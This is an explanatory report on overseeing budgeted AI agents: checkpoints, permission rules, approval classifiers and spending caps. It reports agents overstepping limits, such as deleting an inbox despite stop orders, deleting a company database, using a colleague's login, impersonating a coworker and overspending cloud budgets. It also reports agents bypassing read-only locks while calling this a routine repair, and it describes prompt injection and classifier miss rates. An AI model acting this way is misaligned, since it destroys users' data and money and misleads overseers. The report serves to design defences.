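# Human oversight of self-directed AI agents with budgets: what checkpoints can and cannot catch

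## What a self-directed agent is and where people can check it

A self-directed agent is a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, that chooses its own steps towards a goal, uses tools and decides how to spend the budget people have given it. While a chatbot answers and waits for the next question, an agent can search the web, write and run programs, rent computers and start further agents, and it may work for hours or days before anyone looks at the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override the behaviour of an automated system. Much of the oversight of agents happens at checkpoints, where a person can inspect the work and approve, change or stop it.

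In an invented example, a small firm that sells garden tools wants a database of its competitors' prices. The owner gives an agent $3,000 and five days to build it, then goes back to running the shop. The agent may rent cloud machines (computers in a provider's data centre, billed by the hour) and start three subagents, which are agents that do part of the task for it.

### The loop, the harness and the trace

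*Trustworthy agents*, a post by Claude developer Anthropic, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input.

The model only produces text, so other software carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model receives the prompt and returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as "fetch this page". If it requests a tool call, the software executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model returns a final message. A run is one complete attempt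 at a task, from instruction to final result.

For the garden firm, the agent might request a competitor's price page, receive an error, and request the same page by another route in the next round. Nobody programmed that detour beforehand. Any result can change the plan, so the agent keeps planning until the run ends. The closing message ("the database is ready") only describes the output. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the changes it made along the way. For the firm, those include the database, any machines still running, and any files the agent moved.

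The software around the model is called the harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, contrasts this setup with an older kind of automation, in which a developer codes the sequence of steps and the model fills in certain places. With an agent, the code sets only the conditions under which the model chooses its own sequence. An overseer therefore has no script to read in advance, and much of the practical control is in the harness, which can withhold a tool, hold an action until a person approves it, or keep records. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, add two more parts: the environment in which the actions take effect, and the delegator, the person or institution that grants the goal and the authority. They distinguish the delegator from people who are merely affected by the actions. If an agent requests pages from competitors'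 web servers, for example, those competitors are affected but haven't agreed to anything.

The record of a run is its trace: the messages, the tool calls, their results and the agent's stated reasons. It is the overseer's best evidence, but it is incomplete. In Codex, the model's reasoning comes back as a short summary beside an encrypted block. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the harness compacts the earlier history, replacing it with something shorter. Bolin describes a form of compaction in which part of the replacement is encrypted too. The harness may still hold the full original log, but a person cannot read all of the history the model is working from. Liu recommends keeping compaction summaries as records too. Even a complete trace can mislead. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not match what drove its actions,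 and that its reports can conceal failures.

Subagents make an agent's work harder to follow. Suppose the price agent assigns a third of the competitors to each of its three subagents. Each subagent runs its own loop, with its own prompt and trace, and sends back a result. An owner who follows only the main agent sees just the three instructions and the three summaries. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, notes that the main agent's instruction appears in the subagent's conversation where a user's message normally would, so the task looks fully authorised. If the main agent writes "get the wholesale prices as well", nothing in the subagent's conversation shows that the owner never asked for them.

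### Four parts of a task

Whether a run went well depends on more than the finished database. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write a task as S = (G, I, A, B), where G is the goal, I the invariants (conditions that must hold), A the authorised actions and B the budget. The owner might fill it in like this:

- Goal: by the end of the fifth day, a database with the current prices of 2,000 products at twelve competitors.
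- Conditions: every price carries its source page and date, and the agent's requests never slow a competitor's shop down.
- Authorised actions: reading public web pages and the firm's product list, renting machines in one cloud account, starting up to three subagents, writing to the project's own database.
- Budget: $3,000 and five days.

The goal, the authorised actions, the conditions and the budget need different tests. The goal G only has to hold in the last state of the run. Every action has to be in the authorised set A, and a single action outside it is a breach however good the result. The conditions have to hold wherever they apply, which may be halfway through the run, and the budget is a running total. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish completing a task from completing it within policy, which also requires that every action belongs to A and that the invariants hold.

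So the agent can fill the database by the end of the week and still fail in other ways. It might have filled 300 gaps with prices from an old catalogue and stamped them with today's date, which breaks a condition. It might have logged in to a site where it had permission only to read public pages, or left machines running overnight and spent $3,700. Someone who looks up a few products in the database will probably notice none of this. An agent can also miss the goal without breaking anything else, for example by stopping on the third day and reporting that two shops block automated visitors. Wang and colleagues call this safe termination, provided the task specification allows for stopping or handing over to a person, and many owners would prefer it.

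Wang and colleagues give an example of an unauthorised action from the log of an agent in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code over the company chat, then copy the code and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never copied the code or changed the account name back. The chat software allowed the renaming because administrators may rename accounts, but nobody had wanted the agent to do it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, recommends that tools show the difference between an agent's technical permissions and the user's intention. The A in the formula stands for the intention, but a harness can enforce only the permissions,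 so somebody has to translate the intention into permissions before the run starts.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, which its own computation uses up, from its external budget, which its actions commit in the world. The internal budget is mostly tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and it is one running total with one cap. The external budget can include several resources, such as money, time and stock, each with its own limit, and saving one often means using more of another. For example, more cloud machines would finish the price database sooner but cost more.

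The experiments in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) allow each run ten hours and 5 million tokens. Output tokens count double toward that limit, and input tokens reused from an earlier call count as a tenth. The agent can check its remaining time and tokens at any point. This helps it plan, but seeing a balance doesn't prevent overspending the way a hard cap does, which is software that refuses any spending beyond the limit. Tokens also cost money, so an owner who checks only the cloud provider's bill misses part of the spending.

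### Four sources of trouble

The same bad action can have different causes, and Anthropic's post on auto mode distinguishes four. The first is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, it might empty a table that it thinks is its own scratch copy but is actually the live price list of the firm's web shop.

In overreach, by contrast, the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised to reach it. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side versions of a code project, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other access keys. Overreach is hard to spot because it involves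 no hostile reasoning and each step looks like a keen employee solving a problem.

Outsiders can also plant instructions in material the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. A competitor's page might contain invisible text telling automated visitors to send their own firm's price list to a certain address. The model receives both that text and the page's prices as tool results, and a vulnerable model may follow the planted instructions. Anthropic notes that the danger grows with the openness of the environment, because attackers have more places to plant text, and with the number of tools, because a successful attacker can do more.

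The last case is an agent that pursues its own aims. Anthropic reported in the auto mode post that it tests every model for this but did not see it in practice at the time. It has since published case studies on its alignment blog of models that act against the user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model or steering a human coworker. The signs include altered records and hidden code changes.

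Blocking an action as the agent attempts it works against all four causes, but how well the other kinds of checking work depends heavily on the cause. An agent that makes an honest mistake tends to report it as fact, because its understanding of the situation is wrong. An agent that oversteps its authority may well report this openly, as a problem it solved. A planted instruction can reach the agent days after the owner approved a plan that showed no sign of it. If the agent has aims of its own, its report and stated reasons are suspect, so the reviewer needs evidence the agent could not edit, such as the cloud provider's bill.

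### Where a person can stand

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) divides a run into phases of specification, action and inspection. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four forms of oversight work among software developers, which cover the same span: control in advance, planning with the agent, watching in real time and reviewing afterwards. A slightly finer division gives seven points where people can check the agent.

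| Position | What the person sees | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Setting permissions and budget | Tools, accounts, folders and spending limits | How the agent will combine them |
| Plan review, before work starts | The proposed steps | Exact commands, and whatever the agent has yet to discover |
| Action approval | One proposed action | The earlier steps that give it its meaning |
| Milestone review, during the run | The work and the spending so far | How each result came about |
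| Live watching | Messages and tool calls as they appear | Parallel work by subagents, and which line will turn out to matter |
| Final check | The finished product and the agent's report | Actions that left no mark on the product |
| Later audit | The stored trace, bills and outside logs | Anything the harness did not keep |

Following one breach through all seven checkpoints shows how much a reviewer's view changes from one to the next. The garden firm buys spare parts from a competitor and has a customer login for the competitor's trade portal. On the second day, the competitor's public shop blocks a subagent, which then finds the login in the firm's shared folder, signs in and copies the wholesale prices.

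The owner gave the agent access to the shared folder because it needed the product list stored there. The settings screen showed a folder name and a switch for web access, and both looked harmless. The plan the owner then reviewed included the line "retry blocked sites by other means", which is sensible if the agent has no access to passwords. A person who reviews a plan this general cannot catch an error in a command that the agent will write two days later.

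Action approval offers the best opportunity to catch the problem, if the prompt shows what the agent is about to do. An owner who sees the login and the portal's address can refuse, but one who is asked only whether the agent may run a script called "fetch_prices" has no way to know what is being approved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a general weakness of approval prompts, which is that people cannot see what authority they are lending. Here, the owner is lending the firm's standing as a customer. Requiring a prompt for every action is not practical either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action once the chains grow long, and calls instead for human decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

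At a milestone review on the third day, the owner sees prices from all twelve shops and $1,100 spent, which looks like excellent progress. Someone watching live could have seen the login, but only for about a second in one of four parallel streams. According to Mitchell and colleagues, such a watcher has to follow the agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the arguments it passes, its changes of plan and the content it produces. A monitor is software, often another model, that reads a run and flags or blocks what looks wrong. It doesn't have lapses of attention, but it still needs information showing that this login was off limits.

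At the final check, the only signs of the breach are a column of oddly low prices and a sentence claiming full coverage. An auditor who later opens the subagent's trace will find the login within minutes, provided the harness stored that trace and not only the summary the subagent sent back. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats such records as necessary for anyone to contest what an agent did. But the audit comes too late to keep the firm from misusing its customer account, and if the records are gone, the competitor may have the only log.

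Some breaches contain no single action that a person would refuse. Zhu and Cai point out that a sequence of individually permitted calls can add up to an impermissible result. Suppose all three subagents read pages from the same small shop's site, each at a rate the owner would happily approve, and together they make the site very slow. This is a cumulative violation, a breach that people can see only by relating an action to earlier steps that each looked permitted. An approval prompt shows one request at a time, so it will never reveal this kind of breach. The person approving requests needs the combined count across all the subagents, which is available only if someone set up the harness to keep it.

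## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

So far, the garden firm's list of authorised actions only records what the owner wants. To enforce it, the owner has to list every action the agent could take with its tools, sort those actions by the harm they could do, choose a rule for each, and build the rules into accounts and software before the run starts.

The list should cover everything the tools can do, which is usually more than the owner has in mind. Access to a cloud account lets the agent rent a machine, and often lets it delete a disk too. A tool that runs programs is the hardest to list fully, because a program can do almost anything its computer can do. Users often miss this when they write rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule letting some commands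 run unasked. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because interpreters run whatever code they receive. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Python run unasked.

Four questions help to sort the list: whether someone can undo the action, what it costs, whom it affects outside the firm, and what information it could expose. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, drew similar dimensions from 538 agent tools: what a tool does, how sensitive its data is, and whether its effects reach other people, money or the physical world. The worst answer should determine where an action belongs. For example, sending an email costs nothing,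 but nobody can recall it.

A model can draft the list by sorting tools from their names and descriptions, but someone should check it. When Yan had a model label 100 tools it had not seen, its labels completely matched the human ones for 69%. In a simulation of "never" rules, labelling errors let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped.

The usual rules for an agent's actions are "allow", "ask" and "never". "Allow" suits actions that cost little money, are easy to undo and affect only the project. "Never" suits harmful actions that the task doesn't need. "Ask" suits actions that the task might need, where the right answer depends on details nobody knows yet. The owner can also move an action from one group to another by changing the conditions the agent works in. For example, a backup that the agent can't delete makes overwriting a database trivial instead of serious.

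### Why an instruction is not a limit

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting her inbox anyway. A screenshot described by the software developer Simon Willison shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 PM, then sent messages at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 telling it to stop. The agent kept issuing commands, one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. According to *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the British accountants' body ICAEW, she had to switch off her computer to stop it.

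Yue attributed the failure to compaction of the agent's history. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction dropped out of the text the model was working from. Compaction may not have been the only cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but may have missed one. Either way, the small test inbox could not have revealed a failure that appears only when the history grows long.

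The instruction to wait for confirmation existed only as text in the conversation, and nothing outside the model enforced it. If Yue had connected the agent through an account that could read mail but not delete it, the agent could not have deleted the emails even after losing the instruction. OpenClaw's security documentation calls guardrails in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) "soft guidance only" and assigns hard enforcement to tool policy, approvals and sandboxing (confining a program to a closed-off part of the computer). By default, though, OpenClaw lets commands run on the user's machine without an approval prompt.

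An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and continued each one with a second model playing the user and simulating the computer's responses. The agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. Without a written rule, the three models they tested got around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, though an agent could reasonably have taken the error for a broken setting. They then added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never broke it, but Kimi K3 did in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of these, it called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and concluded that it had to work around it.

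Written limits are still worth having. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested agents on harmless tasks using pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included a passage on what the user had authorised. Removing that passage raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. A clear sentence about scope therefore prevents much overreach and is easy to write, but it can't be the only protection for anything the owner would hate to lose.

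### Putting the rules into credentials and the harness

A rule is hardest for an agent to break when it is built into the credential, the password or access token the agent uses to reach a service. For example, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. ICAEW reports that the deletion took nine seconds, with the founder watching. The agent afterwards quoted a rule that it must "NEVER" run destructive git commands (git tracks versions of code) unless asked, but the deletion did not go through git. The AI Incident Database records that the agent sent a single command to the hosting provider, Railway, using a token created only for managing web addresses. Railway's tokens carried full permissions whatever their purpose, and Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so the command deleted both. A token that could only manage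 web addresses would have stopped the command, whatever instructions the agent had read or remembered.

The harness enforces rules that credentials can't express, such as which websites the agent may open or which actions must wait for a person. The agent must not be able to change these settings. The read-only lock in Lim and Neo's test failed because the agent could unlock the file itself. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra removed two locks in turn, described each removal as a routine repair, and finished the job without locking the file again. Some products guard against this. OpenClaw's configuration tool won't change the settings that control whether commands need approval. If a project file requests the mode without permission checks, Claude Code starts the session in manual mode instead, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

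For the price database, the owner's rules might look like this:

| Action | Worst likely outcome | Rule | Where the rule is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public pages at the twelve shops | A small shop's site slows down | Allow | A web gateway opens only those twelve sites and counts requests from all subagents together |
| Write to the project database | Lost work | Allow | A separate database account, with nightly copies the agent cannot delete |
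| Rent machines, start subagents | Wasted money | Allow, up to a limit | A cloud account restricted to small machines; the harness stops at three subagents |
| Buy a price list or subscription | Money gone, firm bound by a contract | Ask | The agent has no card details, so the owner pays |
| Email a competitor | An embarrassing message nobody can recall | Ask | The agent can save drafts but not send them |
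| Log in to any shop or portal | Misuse of the firm's customer account | Never | No logins in the agent's folder; the gateway blocks submitted forms |
| Change the firm's own web shop | Customers see wrong prices | Never | The agent has no account there |
| Change its own permissions | Every other rule fails | Never | Only the owner's account can edit the settings |

Most of these rules never interrupt the owner. The biggest change is to the shared folder, which held both the product list and the login for the trade portal. The agent now gets only a copy of the product list. Lim and Neo's results suggest that this precaution is reasonable. In another of their scenarios, the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file. The models used the colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. Agents that find such a login probably use it more often than that, because in some sessions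 the agent never came across it.

The gateway has to cover the rented machines as well as the agent's own computer. Otherwise, a script running in the cloud could open any site. The table also doesn't control the quality of the agent's work, so an agent that is allowed to write to the database can still write wrong prices into it.

### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Standing rules should spare people repeated decisions and stop overreach before it starts. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as booking an airport ride and tidying an inbox. Eleven were part of the assigned task, and seven were overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

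Yan compared three designs. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had judged each action beforehand. It let eight run and passed ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. People in the third group first set their own rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

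| | Approve every action | Model decides or asks | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection. After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan estimated that they trailed per-action approval by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They trailed the model-based design by 14.5 points, but that gap was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably reduce total time. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

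The main reason is that most of the rules put off the decision. Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreaching actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Private information is the clearest case, because the assigned task never needed any. A "never" rule there would have blocked two overreaching actions without hindering the task, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't know in advance what the agent would request, so keeping the choice open may have looked prudent.

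People with standing rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, against 40% among people who were asked about every action. Selection explains part of this gap, since anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, which left the more permissive people answering. But it can't explain the whole gap. Of all overreaching actions, including those that "never" rules blocked, 60% went ahead under standing rules and 40% under per-action approval. Perhaps people who had written rules felt already protected, or perhaps a prompt looked more legitimate when it came from their own rule. We can't tell from Yan's data which explanation is right.

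The study also can't isolate the effect of writing the rules oneself, because the groups differed in several other ways, including when people decided, how many prompts they saw and how broad each decision was. The category "spending money" covers both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so people might have chosen fewer "ask" rules if the categories had been narrower. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, though the gap was slightly larger in the original random sample. No real money or messages were at stake, which may have made approval easier.

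An owner can treat an "ask" rule as a postponed decision. Yan suggests that software should show people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce, and offer narrower rules once a pattern appears, such as allowing messages to one recipient while asking about new ones. The two "ask" rules in the garden firm's table cover purchases and emails, which should be rare and which the owner must complete by hand.

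### Letting a model approve actions

The alternative to asking a person for approval is to ask another model. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed five commercial agents, along with 21 papers and open-source systems, and found that the commercial products tended to offer only constant permission requests or review by a model that users can't always control. People approve the great majority of the prompts they get, so companies have been moving to review by models. Claude Code now starts terminal sessions on every plan in auto mode, which uses this kind of review. Users who have never changed their settings may therefore have a model approving the agent's actions.

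Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic's engineering post. The first runs unchecked and covers tools that can't change anything, such as file search, along with actions the user has explicitly allowed. Auto mode ignores the broadest of those permissions, including blanket approval for Python. File edits inside the project folder form the second tier and also run unchecked, because a person can review and undo them later. In the third tier, a model called a classifier decides whether to allow each remaining action, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and new subagents.

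The classifier works in two stages. First it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overreaching actions from its own records:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
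| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second look removes nearly all false alarms but lets more overreach through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, it treated "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. In others, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. The danger is usually visible in the command itself, but the limits of consent depend on what the user meant, and people tend to state goals without listing the means. If the garden firm's owner writes "get prices from all twelve shops", a classifier could treat that as permission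 to log in at the twelfth. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The owner can help by stating that the agent may use only public pages and may not log in.

Anthropic lets the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its tools. This way, the agent can't influence the classifier's decision by justifying an action, and text planted on a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. When the main agent hands a task to a subagent, the classifier checks the task. It checks the subagent's whole history when the results come back, but this second check only adds a warning to the results.

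When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and continues the run, looking for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the harness stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running without a user interface, so that nobody can be asked, the harness ends the run. On long tasks, false alarms alone can reach the limit. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 5,000 harmless tool calls would on average use up all twenty blocks. Harmful actions can also get through. If each overreaching action independently had a 17% chance of going unblocked, an agent that attempted ten of them would succeed at least once about 84% of the time.

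### Newer figures and outside tests

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger comparison. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. In a separate exercise with the safety organisation Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%. Both results are encouraging, but they mostly measure whether the classifier recognises danger, which it already did well. Neither repeats the test on real overreach, where the difficulty was consent. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", actions the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

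Other companies use similar reviewers, but they review different shares of the work. In OpenAI's Codex, most actions run inside a sandbox, and only those that would leave it need approval. Trębacz and colleagues report that, typically, of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 go to the reviewing model, which refuses seven. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases, but actions that stay inside the sandbox never go to it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox's limits stay the same. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, another maker of coding tools, reports that the company's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The classifier can also read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it.

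That ability matters because a harmless-looking command can start harmful code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the classifier was GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's models. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and 71.6% without any approval. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%, though the runs without approval used a different harness.

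Wu and colleagues propose first running each command in a closed copy of the workspace, without internet access, and showing the approving model what changed. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with this check, using the same models, harm on the hidden-code tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The check wrongly blocked 2.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. In a separate comparison, a model that had to predict a command's effects by reading the files caught as much harm but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

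A trial run works only for effects that stay inside the copy, because nobody can roll back a message or a login once it reaches someone else's server. The price agent could test its data-cleaning scripts this way, but it mostly sends requests to other companies' sites. For those requests, the garden firm has to rely on the gateway and on keeping the portal login out of the agent's folder.

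## Setting a budget the agent cannot exceed

The garden firm's rules let the agent rent machines "up to a limit", so the owner now has to enforce a limit of $3,000. An alert only reports spending, but a hard cap can enforce the limit. A reservation acts even earlier, because the harness sets aside the most a call could cost before the call starts and refuses the call if the budget doesn't cover that amount.

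Many services offer both spending alerts and caps, and it is easy to set up the wrong one. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026), a vendor's guide, explains the difference at two model providers. OpenAI's spend alerts notify the team when monthly usage passes a threshold, but requests keep going through. A separate hard-limit option makes requests fail once tracked spending reaches the limit. At Anthropic, an organisation can set a monthly cap and further limits for individual workspaces under it. Requests beyond a limit return an error message with the time access resumes. These limits cover only what the agent buys from that provider, so the cloud machines need their own limit.

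Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services should cap spending unless the customer opts out, because a warning email doesn't help someone who is asleep. The usual objection is that a cap could take down a business's website. The garden firm can avoid this by giving the agent a separate cloud account, so that reaching the project's cap never takes down the web shop.

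Caps on cloud spending are new and incomplete. Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched a monthly spend limit in September 2026, at first for a limited number of customers. According to AWS, it blocks new resources from launching about seven days before a project would reach its limit. That schedule suits a steady monthly bill, but a job meant to spend its whole budget in five days would be inside the seven-day window from the start.

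Google Cloud made its spend caps generally available in November. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that they cover only Google's Gemini models, its agent platform and two services for running code, not ordinary rented machines. Google Cloud promises that caps on AI services take effect within minutes, but the customer still pays for whatever the agent spends in those minutes, so the bill can slightly exceed even a hard cap.

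### The $6,531 network scan

In May 2026 an agent tried to scan DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. According to Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, the agent first asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could build an index. It mentioned a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

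The operator had given the agent full access to AWS. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent decided it needed five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating the whole installation. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the scan. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", but tighter limits on the account would also have made the bill much smaller, even with a worse agent.

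An ordinary budget alert would probably have come too late, because cloud companies record usage first and work out its price afterwards. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass a threshold before the notification arrives. If the $6,531 built up evenly over 24 hours, the agent was spending about $272 an hour. At that rate, it could have spent roughly $2,200 to $3,300 between two updates, which could use up the garden firm's entire budget.

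An agent's action shows up much sooner than its cost. InfoQ notes that AWS's event log records the launch of a machine within minutes, so an alert on launches can reach the owner while the bill is still small. Better still, the owner can block expensive machine types on the account.

Limits on the number and size of machines also let the owner work out the worst case without billing data. Suppose the garden firm's account allows at most ten machines, none costing more than $1 an hour. Five days have 120 hours, so the machines can cost at most $1,200, however badly the agent behaves and however late the bill arrives. Storage, data transfer and tokens need their own limits. The same limits help if someone steals the agent's credentials. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day after attackers took its access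 keys and used them to run AI models.

### Reserving the money before each call

A reservation closes the gap between spending and counting. Let B be the budget, S the money already spent, and H the money held for calls still in progress. Before a call with worst-case cost w, the harness checks whether

w ≤ B − S − H.

Before each call, the harness estimates the most the call could cost. It adds this estimate to the money already spent and the money reserved for calls still running. If the total is more than the budget, it refuses the call. Otherwise it reserves the estimated amount and lets the call run. When the call ends, the harness releases the reservation and adds the actual cost to the amount spent. Total spending can't exceed the budget as long as no call costs more than the amount reserved for it. For a call to a model, that amount is the price of the input plus the price of the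 longest output the call allows.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, compared the reservation rule with five controls already in use. In each run, an agent kept retrying a task, and the control had to keep its spending within two cents. All five controls went over the cap in all 30 of their runs, while the reservation rule never did. Three of the five limited steps or turns, which doesn't limit spending, because a single step can be expensive. The other two tracked cost but checked it only after each call returned, so they let through one call too many. Khan had turned off the model's randomness, which made the 30 runs of each control nearly identical, so together they provide little more evidence than a single run. The reservation rule also had no overruns in a further 160 runs with varying randomness, which is better evidence.

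The rule fails if the worst-case estimate is too low. Some models generate hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and the provider bills for these tokens even though the output limit doesn't restrict them. For such models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's limits on reasoning and using reservations as a backup. The guarantee would also fail if prices rose during a run or the provider underreported usage.

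Reservations leave money idle. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the median was 2.5 times. Counting the tokens exactly before each call reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added roughly one to two seconds per call. In a live test with 40 tasks and a cap of five cents, the harness ran 22 tasks and refused 18, although the agent had spent only 4.04 cents, leaving almost a fifth of the budget unused.

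Suppose the garden firm has $900 left in its budget, and a job to collect prices will probably cost $150 but could cost $700. The harness holds $700 until the job ends, leaving $200 for everything else. The owner can free most of the held money by having the agent split the job into pieces that can cost at most $100 each and run them one at a time.

### Three subagents and one balance

Now suppose that $900 remains and each of the three subagents is ready to start a $700 job. All three read the balance at the same moment, see that it covers the job, and start. Together they have committed $2,100, which is $1,200 more than the firm has left. Each check was correct when the subagent made it, but they overspent because there is a delay between reading the balance and recording the new commitment, during which the other subagents still see the old figure.

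One remedy is a lock, which makes checking and reserving a single step that only one subagent can take at a time. The first subagent reserves $700, and the next two find only $200 left, so the harness rejects their requests. The other remedy is to split the allowance before the subagents start. If each receives $300 and the harness subtracts the full $900 from the shared balance, they can't spend the same money twice. But none of them can start a $700 job either, so an equal split would stop the work. The owner could instead give $700 to one subagent and $100 to each of the others.

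Khan reproduced this race with three simultaneous calls to a Claude model. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the worst-case estimate was 31 per call. The table gives caps and spending in thousandths of a cent.

| Setup | Cap | Calls that ran | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
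| Allowance split in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Allowance split in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

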